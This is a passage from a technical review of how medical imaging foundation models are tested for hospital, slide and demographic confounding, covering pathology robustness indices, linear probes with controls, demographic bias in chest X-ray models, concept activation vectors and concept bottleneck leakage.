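| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |

A developer choosing the model that classifies cancer type most accurately would pick Phikon-v2, which has the lowest index. Part of its accuracy may come from recognising the centre. For example, one centre supplied no liver or stomach cancers, so a classifier that recognises that centre can rule out two of the five cancer types. De Jong and colleagues doubt that such accuracy would carry over to new centres.

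In Virchow2's representation, neighbouring tiles share a cancer type more often than a medical centre, but a linear classifier can still identify the centre for 95.7% of tiles. A high index therefore doesn't mean that the network has discarded information about the centre.

The researchers then traced each error to the neighbours that caused it. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a tile the most common label among its neighbours, so these are the neighbours with the label that the tile was wrongly given. This analysis used only breast and colon cancer, the two types available from all five centres. If the representation contained no information about the centre, a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The share was also above a fifth in every other model.

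The linear classifier was also more likely to misclassify tiles that the nearest-neighbour method had misclassified because of their medical centre. This suggests that a trained classifier does not simply learn to ignore the centre, though some tiles may be hard for any method.

One objection is that the centre is a real difference between images, so a general-purpose network should represent it and developers can remove it later. De Jong and colleagues reply that removing it will probably damage the medical information too, because centres treat different patients and the features for centre and disease are unlikely to be perpendicular. Later repairs, described below, did better than this reply suggests, although none completely removed the centre's influence.

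### Neighbours from the same slide

Tiles can also resemble each other because they come from the same slide. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on 2,770 tiles from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient and each containing healthy tissue and at least two grades of cancer. Between 55% and 64% of a tile's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide, compared with about 11% by chance. All nine biopsies came from the same institution, so differences between hospitals cannot explain this. Some of the similarity is probably biological, since one patient's glands tend to look alike, and some comes from how the laboratory stained the slide.

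This grouping makes diagnosis harder for new patients. A nearest-neighbour classifier using Virchow2's representations identified the tissue grade in 71.8% of tiles when its examples came from the tile's own slide, but in only 47.2% when they came from the other eight slides, even though those supplied far more examples.

A tester should therefore exclude tiles from the same slide when listing a tile's neighbours. The formula for R_k does not exclude them, and in the dataset of de Jong and colleagues up to 9 of the 50 neighbours could come from the same slide. These count as sharing both class and centre, which moves the ratio towards 1. If 12 of the other 41 neighbours share the class and 24 share the centre, the ratio is 12/24 = 0.5 without the nine same-slide tiles and 21/33 = 0.64 with them.

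Models that grouped images less by slide did not grade them more accurately. Virchow2 had the lowest share of same-slide neighbours but tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. HistoEncoder, a smaller model trained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on new slides, 59.7%, even though its representations identified the slide more reliably than any other model's. These rankings are uncertain because they come from only nine slides, but they show that testers have to measure diagnostic performance separately from slide grouping.

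### PathoROB and its version of the index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced a larger test called PathoROB in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. It has four datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that develops pathology models.

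PathoROB also uses the name "robustness index", but for a different quantity. It excludes neighbours from the tile's own slide and counts only two kinds of pairs: those with the same class but different centres (SO) and those with different classes but the same centre (OS). The index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

and ranges from 0 to 1. It leaves out pairs that share both class and centre, because their similarity could come from either, and pairs that share neither.

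In the example with 500 pairs, 300 shared the class and 400 shared the centre. If 250 pairs shared both, then SO = 50 and OS = 150, so RI = 50/200 = 0.25. If 300 shared both, SO = 0 and RI = 0. If only 200 did, RI = 100/300 = 0.33. R is 0.75 in all three cases, so neither index can be converted into the other, and a PathoROB score of 0.86 can't be compared with an R of 1.2.

Chance depends on the dataset here too. With C equally common classes and M equally common centres, a random representation has an RI of about

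(M − 1) / ((M − 1) + (C − 1))

This gives 0.5 for the two classes and two centres that PathoROB takes from Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. It gives 2/7, or 0.29, for the oesophagus dataset, which has six classes and three centres. PathoROB scores are usually averages over several datasets, and an average can hide opposite results. Phikon-v2 scores 0.77 on the oesophagus dataset, well above chance, and 0.02 on Camelyon, where nearly all the informative neighbours come from the same centre and have the wrong class. Its average is 0.47, which looks close to chance.

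Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 models they tested. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, the robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to be higher for models with more training data (correlation of 0.692). BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, reports that the hospital could be identified from the representations with 88–98% accuracy. Models trained on images together with text reports were among the most robust.

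### From neighbours to diagnostic errors

A representation that groups images by hospital is dangerous mainly when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

PathoROB includes an experiment that deliberately produces such errors. Suppose a developer trains a linear classifier on 100 tumour tiles and 100 normal tiles from hospitals A and B. In the first round, each hospital supplies 50 of each, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis. In the next round, hospital A supplies 75 tumour tiles and 25 normal ones, and hospital B supplies the reverse. In the last round, all the tumour tiles come from A and all the normal tiles from B. The size of the training set and the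 overall share of tumours stay the same, and the test set stays balanced, so any systematic fall in accuracy comes from the link between hospital and diagnosis.

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) repeated this experiment with 20 models and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model lost. For example, a model whose accuracy on a two-class task falls from 95% to 79.2% has lost 15.8 of its 45 points above chance, or about 35%. Models with a higher PathoROB index lost less, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets when the test tiles came from the training hospitals. On new hospitals, where other differences also affect accuracy, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.84. The neighbour test therefore helps predict which models will learn a hospital shortcut.

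Evidence from less artificial settings is more mixed. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, tested eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals. Models that clustered slides more by hospital tended to classify tumours less accurately. This clustering accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy between models when a simple classifier used average representations, and 35% when the classifier learned which tiles to weight. Eight models are too few to say much about cause. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* varied the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumours under controlled conditions. It reports encouraging robustness for three foundation models, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Information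 about the laboratory may therefore do little harm if the developer's training data show that it doesn't predict the disease.

### A margin for every image

Grisi and colleagues also criticise PathoROB's index. It only counts neighbours, so two models with the same counts get the same score even if one places the misleading tiles much closer. It gives one number for the whole dataset, so it cannot show which tiles are vulnerable. It also excludes tiles with no SO or OS pairs among their k nearest neighbours.

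The last problem is serious on Camelyon. PathoROB chooses the k at which nearest neighbours best predict the biological class, which was 11 here. But most of a tile's closest neighbours share both its class and its centre, and the index does not count these. The first one it does count typically appeared at about rank 149 among 20,400 tiles. As a result, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to a model's score, and different models were scored on different tiles.

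These close neighbours also explain how a model can score almost 0 on the index and still be accurate. A nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 distinguishes tumour from normal tissue on Camelyon with 95.4% accuracy. Phikon-v2's representation groups each hospital's tumour tiles together and does the same for normal tiles, so the nearest neighbours of a tile from a known hospital have the right label. The classifier can't rely on this for a tile from a new hospital, because there are no groups from that hospital to match it with.

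The replacement that Grisi and colleagues propose is the cross-confounder robustness margin, or CRoMa. For each tile, the tester finds the five nearest tiles with the same class but another centre and calculates their average cosine distance, d_SO. The tester does the same for the five nearest tiles with another class but the same centre, which gives d_OS. The margin is

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

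The margin lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if tiles with the same disease are closer. For example, if d_SO is 0.20 and d_OS is 0.30, the margin is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. Multiplying all distances by the same factor does not change the margin, so uniformly spreading out a model's representations does not raise it.

On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest median, 0.20, but the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of tiles in Virchow2 and 22.5% in CONCH. In Hibou-L, it was zero or negative for 99.3% of tiles, although nearest neighbours identified tumours with 97.1% accuracy. In every model, the worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin. DINOv2-B, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, had a higher median than 11 of the pathology models, so training on millions of tissue images does not by itself produce a representation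 organised by disease. But DINOv2-B was slightly less accurate at identifying tumours than any of those 11.

The new margin adds little for ranking models. On Camelyon, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from PathoROB's index, and both nearly matched the ranking from a simpler test of how accurately nearest neighbours identify the hospital. The margin's advantage is that a tester can pick out the tiles with negative margins and check whether they belong mostly to a particular hospital or a rare type of tumour. Grisi and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this use.

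Pretraining data can also affect the results. Midnight-12k, which was pretrained only on TCGA, ranked first on PathoROB's TCGA dataset but seventh on Camelyon. It also ranked first on the oesophagus dataset, even after the researchers removed the TCGA cases, so overlap between pretraining and test data explains only part of its result.

All these measures require the tester to know the possible confounder and have labels for it. A tester who has recorded only the hospital won't find out that the network groups images by the patient's age. The hospital label also combines the scanner, the stain and the mix of patients, and a low score doesn't show which of them is responsible.

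### What t-SNE and PCA plots can show

Many papers plot a representation with each image as a dot. This reduces hundreds or thousands of numbers per image to two, and the reduction method determines what a reader can conclude from the plot.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the representations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and uses these as the plot's two axes. Distances on the plot are never larger than the true distances, so two groups far apart on the plot are also far apart in the representation. But groups that overlap on the plot may be separate in a direction that it leaves out. In the invented retinal network, the camera number varies far more than the lesion number. If both hospitals have equal numbers of healthy and diseased eyes, the camera number accounts for 99.75% of the variance, so a plot of the first component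 alone would separate the two hospitals but not the healthy and diseased eyes.

The other common method, t-SNE, arranges the dots so that images with similar representations are likely to be close together. It does not try to preserve larger distances, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little. Changing the random start or the settings can also change the plot. Such a plot can suggest that images group by hospital, but it cannot measure how strongly.

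De Jong and colleagues coloured each t-SNE plot twice, by cancer type and by medical centre. For Phikon-v2, the clusters matched the centres almost perfectly. Colouring only by cancer type could have hidden this, so papers should publish both versions. In a Camelyon plot from Kömen and colleagues, Phikon-v2's tiles separated first by hospital, while Virchow2's separated first into tumour and normal tissue, then by hospital.

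Meseguer and colleagues measured how strongly the images in these plots group by hospital. They used a silhouette score, which compares an image's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and treated each hospital as a group. The score ranged from 0.028 for one model to 0.686 for another and agreed well with the index of de Jong and colleagues (an absolute correlation of 0.89). But they calculated it from the t-SNE coordinates, so it depends on how t-SNE arranged the dots. Calculating the score on the full representations would avoid this.

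### Repairing the representation

A model with a low score can still be useful. Kömen and colleagues tried standardising the colours of the images and correcting the finished representations for differences between centres. These methods considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the networks themselves. The average PathoROB index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. Performance on other tasks also rose slightly on average. For example, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. This is evidence that information about the centre can be removed without also removing medical information.

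They examined Phikon-v2 more closely on Camelyon tiles from five Dutch centres, none of which had supplied images for the fine-tuning. They clustered the full representations without using labels, then compared the clusters with the centre and tumour labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Before fine-tuning, the clusters had an index of 0.46 with the centre and 0.00 with tumour status. Afterwards, the values were 0.01 and 0.67. In a PCA plot, the three centres that used the same scanner model formed one cloud, while the two with other scanners each formed their own, so the scanner probably contributed more to the original grouping than differences between patients did.

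Again, one result was weaker than the averages. The older Phikon model improved from 0.01 to 0.24 on Camelyon, still below the chance value of 0.5.

Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, which releases two of the repaired models, and they did not describe how the fine-tuning works. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that other researchers therefore cannot reproduce it, and presents an open method, SPECTRA. Its training images show the same pieces of tissue under ten staining protocols and five scanners. The network is given a tile from one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the tile from the same spot among 900 tiles from another combination. Because all 900 have the same stain and scanner, the network can only identify the right one by its tissue.

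SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, with Phikon-v2 rising from 0.47 to 0.84. But the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic. A better check used stains and scanners left out of training. When only the scanner changed, the models found the matching tile among 256 candidates in 75–98% of cases before the repair and more than 99% afterwards. When the stain changed, the range rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. These results show that the repair works for new stains and scanners, but the pieces of tissue were the same as in training, so they don't show whether it works for new tissue.

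In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) also report fewer signs of dataset-specific information after using strongly altered images to train a small add-on to a network. Developers now also use PathoROB scores to promote new models. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents Aignostics' own models as the most robust on a benchmark the company helped create. Independent tests on other hospitals' slides would be more convincing.

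A better neighbour score can come with less reliable probabilities. After SPECTRA was applied to several models, a predicted probability of 80% corresponded less closely to being right 80% of the time. A hospital that replaces its model with a repaired version should therefore recheck its decision thresholds.

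## Testing which clinical findings can be read from the representation

A neighbour test can miss a finding that has little effect on distances, as it would miss the disease in the invented retinal network. A linear probe tests whether a number in the representation, or a weighted sum of several numbers, separates images with the finding from images without it.

### Fitting a probe

The tester freezes the network and computes one representation for each image. Experts label every image for one finding, such as fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). The tester then divides the patients into training, validation and test groups and fits a logistic regression to the training group:

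p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z + b))

Here z is the representation, p is the predicted probability of the finding, w holds one weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. If w · z + b is 2, for example, p is 0.88. The fitting procedure chooses the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ|w|²

where n is the number of training images and yᵢ is 1 if image i shows the finding and 0 if it does not. The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second discourages large weights, and the tester picks its strength λ on the validation patients. The result to report is the AUC on the test patients. For a quantity such as age, the tester fits a linear regression instead and reports R², the share of the variation that the probe explains.

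A more flexible probe might learn to compute the finding from other information in the representation. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), reports that linear probes are less prone to this than non-linear ones. Most classification heads are also linear, so a linear probe measures what such a head could use.

A linear probe can still miss information. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for healthy eyes and either −1 or 1 for diseased eyes. No single threshold separates the two groups, but a small non-linear network can. Sourget and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to predict patients' race from the representations of vision-language models. Nearest neighbours did little better than chance for almost all the models, and linear probes failed on some of them, but small non-linear networks succeeded.

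### Controls

A linear probe can fit its training labels perfectly even when they are unrelated to the representation. If each image is represented by two numbers, three images are three points on a plane. Unless the points lie on one line, a straight line can separate them into any two classes. In general, a probe on d numbers has d + 1 adjustable values, and matching n images to chosen scores means solving n equations. If n is at most d + 1, a solution exists for every set of labels, barring coincidences such as two identical representations. A probe on a class token of 384 numbers can therefore fit any labels on 385 images. Even with 770 images, it can fit half of all possible labellings. Training accuracy in this range can't show whether the representation encodes a finding, and the direction the probe finds may be mostly noise.

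Shuffled labels show how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave language researchers a version of this control. Each word receives a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

The random-label test needs a small change for medical images, because a new patient's random label is unrelated to the training labels. The tester gives all of a patient's images the same random label, refits the probe, and repeats this several times. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which is not about medicine, used ten shuffles. The AUC on test patients should be about 0.5. A higher value suggests that some patients have images in both the training and test sets, and a high training score shows that the probe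 can memorise the random labels.

An untrained network is a stricter comparison. Its random weights still pass on much of the image, so a probe may succeed on information that training did nothing to extract. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used this control with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. They probed four frozen networks for patients' self-reported race. These are the AUCs for three of them on CheXpert:

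| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease on X-rays | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe could predict race equally well from a network that had never been trained on an X-ray, and most of the signal above chance was already present in a network with random weights. A tester who had probed only the first network might have concluded that it had learned to recognise race while learning to detect disease.

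Raw pixels provide another baseline. The tester shrinks each image, for example to 16 by 16 pixels, and fits the same probe to the 256 brightness values. If the probe predicts the finding as well from these values as from the representation, the network has added nothing that the test can detect. Very small images can contain a surprising amount of information. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks predicted race better than chance from X-rays of 4 by 4 pixels.

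The last control is for variables that accompany the finding. Enlarged hearts are more common in old age, so a probe for an enlarged heart may partly detect age. The tester can fit a second probe for age, then check whether the first still works among patients of similar age. In a related check, Gichoya and colleagues found that age, sex, diagnoses and body build together predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for X-rays, so these variables explain little of how well race can be predicted from X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), however, reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos did not transfer well to other hospitals and seemed to depend on such variables. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other hospitals.

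### What probes find in medical images

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted linear classifiers to frozen representations from three vision transformers. RAD-DINO was pretrained on X-rays, BiomedCLIP on biomedical images with text, and DINOv2 on everyday images. The table gives average AUCs on CheXpert.

| Model | 14 X-ray labels | Age group | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
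| BiomedCLIP | 0.733 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.714 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.772 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

In all three models, sex is much easier to read from the representation than the average finding. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the researchers averaged each patient's images before probing for demographics. Errors in the disease labels also lower the scores in the first column, while hospitals usually record sex correctly. RAD-DINO's pretraining images included CheXpert, which may inflate its scores.

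Replacing the linear classifier with a small non-linear network hardly changed the scores for findings on CheXpert. RAD-DINO's score, for instance, went from 0.772 to 0.766. A linear classifier can apparently extract most of the information these representations contain about the findings. On ChestX-ray14, the non-linear network did slightly better, with BiomedCLIP's score rising from 0.751 to 0.768.

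A network can also grade a disease well without making the individual signs easy to read. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a convolutional network to grade osteoarthritis on knee X-rays, then used linear probes to test it for ten signs that radiologists use, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The probes had an average error of 0.680, compared with about 0.53 for networks trained to predict the signs. The grading network may have combined the signs early on, or encoded them non-linearly.

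Medical images other than chest X-rays also contain demographic information. Gichoya and colleagues trained whole networks to predict race and tested them at other institutions, with AUCs of 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. These results show that the images contain the information, but a network trained for diagnosis might still discard it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They froze networks trained for diagnosis and found that age, race and sex could be read from models for X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. Probes can also test whether a representation encodes the scanner or hospital, as they did for the medical centre in pathology.

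### Readable information need not be used

Suppose a chest X-ray network represents each image by two numbers. The first is 1 if there is fluid around the lungs and 0 if not. The second is 1 for men and 0 for women. The classification head has the weights (1, 0) and predicts fluid if its score is above 0.5.

| Patient | Representation | Head's score, weights (1, 0) | Sex probe's score, weights (0, 1) |
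|---|---|---|---|
| Man with fluid | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Woman with fluid | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Man without fluid | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Woman without fluid | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The probe identifies every patient's sex, yet sex has no effect on the diagnosis.

Real networks rarely store two facts in separate numbers. The same network could instead store the sum and the difference of the two numbers, so that a man with fluid becomes (2, 0) and a woman with fluid becomes (1, 1). A head with weights (½, ½) then recovers whether there is fluid, and a probe with weights (½, −½) recovers sex. The head and the probe each use both numbers, but sex still has no effect on the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues describe this case and conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a classifier uses a patient characteristic.

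A tester can measure how much a classifier uses a patient characteristic by removing that information from the representation and checking how much worse the classifier performs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used linear regression to predict every number in the representation from one patient characteristic, then subtracted the predictions. For a characteristic with two values, such as sex, this removes the difference between the two group averages. They then fitted a new linear classifier for each of ten findings and measured the drop in AUC. The main analysis covered 24 characteristics and six models, three of them vision transformers.

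| Characteristic | AUC of the probe for it | Average drop in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read from the representation than sex, but removing information about it lowered performance far more. This large drop doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up, so removing information about it also removes signs of the findings themselves.

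The drop depended mostly on how strongly a characteristic and a finding were associated in the patients. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio. If 300 of 1,000 patients with heart failure have fluid around the lungs, and 100 of 1,000 patients without heart failure do, the odds ratio is (300/700)/(100/900) = 3.9. The absolute value of the log odds ratio accounted for 50.6% of the variation in the drops. Adding a measure of how well the characteristic could be read from the representation explained less than one percentage point more.

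This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the researchers fitted a new classifier after the removal, and this classifier could have used correlated information in place of what was removed. A small drop in performance therefore shows that a classifier can do without sex, but not that the original one ignored it. Second, the subtraction was only linear, and a small non-linear network could still identify sex afterwards with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. When the researchers repeated the removal for five characteristics with a non-linear method, sex and race again mattered least.

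### Whether encoded demographics bias predictions

The dispute began when Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, that X-ray classifiers were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if the patients belonged to under-served groups. Gichoya and colleagues showed how easily networks recognise race, and warned of an enormous risk for medical imaging models. A network that can identify a patient's group could reproduce whatever link between group and diagnosis its training labels contain. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that encoding demographics leads to gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) tests this idea by checking whether fairness gaps correlate with how strongly a model encodes a demographic characteristic.

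Glocker and colleagues object that groups in a test set also differ in age and in how common each disease is. In CheXpert, their classifier wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients who had a finding, compared with 20% of White patients. After they resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease prevalence, both rates were 20%. But the gap persisted for fluid around the lungs, which the classifier detected in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected White patients in the balanced set. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race to make its predictions, though they relied partly on inspecting plots, which they say could miss weak effects.

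The same group was more critical of one foundation model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023). They compared how the model's features were distributed across sexes and racial groups, and found significant differences in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

Kim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the idea that encoding race directly leads to bias. Across their models, the AUC for a finding differed by an average of 0.069 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC. In the six models tested, using a linear method to remove race information from the representations reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Models that depended more on race did not have larger gaps, and DINOv2, which tied for the highest dependence, had the smallest.

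Askari and Golnari obtained a different result for age. They used a method called LEACE to remove linearly readable information about sex, race and age from CheXpert representations, then compared how often small non-linear classifiers labelled ill patients "no finding". With BiomedCLIP, this rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before the removal, and 5.4 points higher after it. With RAD-DINO, the difference fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The average AUC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

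The two studies measured different kinds of gap. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the score for disease and subtracts 0.6 if the patient is under 40. Ill patients score 1 if they are older and 0.4 if they are younger, while healthy patients score 0 and −0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses every young patient with disease. But the AUC within each age group is 1, because ill patients still score higher than healthy ones of the same age. Kim and colleagues tested whether removal narrowed differences in AUC, which cannot reveal this kind of bias. Their results also suggest that linear classifiers use age, since removing it lowered the AUC for findings by 0.012.

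Encoding alone therefore does not show that a classifier is biased, but we can't assume it is harmless. The evidence of harm is strongest for age, though it comes from one hospital's X-rays and three training runs per model. For race, the gap between Black and White patients narrowed after removal from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but that change is too uncertain to rely on, and the gap hardly changed with RAD-DINO. Removal can also shift errors onto another group. With BiomedCLIP, the error rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it.

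### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector connects a probe to the image classifier's output. The tester collects images with and without a finding, such as retinal haemorrhages, then fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their representations at a chosen layer. The vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's decision boundary and points towards the images with the finding.

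The tester next calculates whether moving an image's representation slightly along v raises the score for a diagnosis. If h is the function that computes the score from the representation z, the sensitivity is the inner product

S = ∇h(z) · v

where the gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast the score changes with each number in z. The final result, the TCAV score, is the share of images with that diagnosis for which S is positive. In the two-number X-ray network, the gradient is (1, 0) for every image. S is therefore 1 for the fluid vector (1, 0) and 0 for the sex vector (0, 1).

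The TCAV score can mislead because it uses only the sign of S. If the head's weights were (1, 0.01), sex would hardly affect the diagnosis, but S for sex would be 0.01 for every image, so the TCAV score would be 100%. A report should therefore also give the size of S.

In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) applied the method to a DenseNet-121 that grades retinal photographs. For each of six findings, they used 45 photographs that showed the finding and 45 that didn't, and balanced the other findings between the two sets. The layer they examined has at least 1,024 numbers per image, so a linear classifier could separate any 90 photographs into any two sets. To guard against chance results, they repeated the procedure with 20 different sets of photographs without the finding and kept only findings with a statistically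 significant score.

Microaneurysms ranked highest for mild disease, which agrees with the clinical definition, as it allows no other abnormality at that grade. For moderate disease, the highest-ranked finding was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with the severe grade. The network may have learned something wrong, or the concept vector may represent more than the finding it is named after. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that concept vectors depend heavily on the quality and variety of the example images, and that the method assumes a linear boundary. Small findings may also be harder to capture. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) used concept vectors to alter chest X-rays and had more success with enlarged hearts than with small areas of collapsed lung tissue.

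### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has to make its diagnosis from named findings. One network, g, converts the image x into a score for each finding, and a second, f, predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training it. In independent training, f learns from the experts' labels for the findings. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g produces. In joint training, f and g learn together, and a setting λ determines how much errors in the findings count relative to errors in the diagnosis.

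A doctor who disagrees with a score can change it and see what happens to the diagnosis. Developers can also test which findings matter by leaving them out. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) grades knee osteoarthritis from separately measured signs. Without the measurement of joint-space narrowing, it graded 0% of the most severe cases correctly, down from 88%. Radiologists also rely on this sign for the higher grades.

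The bottleneck can reduce accuracy, since it discards any information the named findings don't capture. Koh and colleagues found no such loss on knee X-rays. With ten signs, the average error in the grade was 0.418 for sequential and joint training and 0.435 for independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) also preserved the accuracy of its original ultrasound classifier, using 34 findings.

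Storås and Sundgaard had less success with retinal photographs. On a mixed test set, their ordinary network graded 81.2% of photographs correctly, compared with 71.9% for a bottleneck with four findings and 24.8% for one with six. Much of this loss probably comes from the training data, because only one collection, with 1,842 photographs, had labels for all six findings. On test photographs from that collection, accuracy was 55.0% for the six-finding model and 66.7% for the ordinary network. But when accuracy was averaged equally over the grades, the six-finding model was slightly better, at 56.0% compared with 55.2%.

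They then corrected the model's mistakes about the findings by hand. Overall accuracy did not improve (54.0%), although the average accuracy across grades rose to 59.0%. Knowing which findings are present is apparently not enough to grade a photograph correctly, perhaps because the grade also depends on how many lesions there are. Correcting the findings only in photographs the model had graded wrongly raised the average to 69.4%, but a clinic would not know in advance which photographs those were.

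Expert labels for every finding are expensive, so some developers do without them. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) describes a four-step method that can be added to a vision transformer. Developers list concepts, compute the image representations and a matrix relating images to concepts, train a layer that converts representations into concept scores, and fit a final layer with few non-zero weights. Testers should still compare the scores with expert labels, because a score may not measure the concept it is named after.

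### Leakage through the concept scores

Even accurate concept scores can carry other information. Suppose half the eyes in a dataset have haemorrhages and half need treatment, but the two are unrelated. The network gives eyes with haemorrhages a score of 0.99 if they need treatment and 0.91 if they do not. Eyes without haemorrhages get 0.09 if they need treatment and 0.01 if they do not. With a threshold of 0.5, every haemorrhage score is correct. But the final network can determine the need for treatment from the exact score, while a doctor would interpret both 0.91 and 0.99 only as confident detections of haemorrhage.

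*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines this leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage is present if the scores contain more information about the diagnosis than the true findings do. In the example, the true findings contain 0 bits of information about the diagnosis and the scores contain 1 bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Scores can also leak information about one another, so that the haemorrhage score partly reveals whether there are microaneurysms.

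Leakage is more likely when the list of findings is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using findings such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy findings don't include. During training, the model may come to encode information about spread in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

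Joint training with a low λ makes the problem worse, because improving the diagnosis lowers the training loss more than distorting the scores raises it. In an artificial task with two findings, training with λ = 0.01 produced scores for the first finding that resembled the diagnosis more than the finding. Models that represent each finding by a whole vector can carry even more hidden information, and Parisini and colleagues argue that these models are more accurate mainly because of it.

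The simplest remedy is to train the two networks independently and round every score to 0 or 1 before making the diagnosis. This prevents the scores' exact values from passing extra information to the diagnosis. In Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray experiments, independent training reduced accuracy only slightly. Even a rounded score may come from the wrong part of the image, though. The score for a collapsed lung might depend on a chest drain, for example, so each finding in the bottleneck needs the same subgroup and external checks as the diagnosis.

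## Splitting the representation into features and naming them

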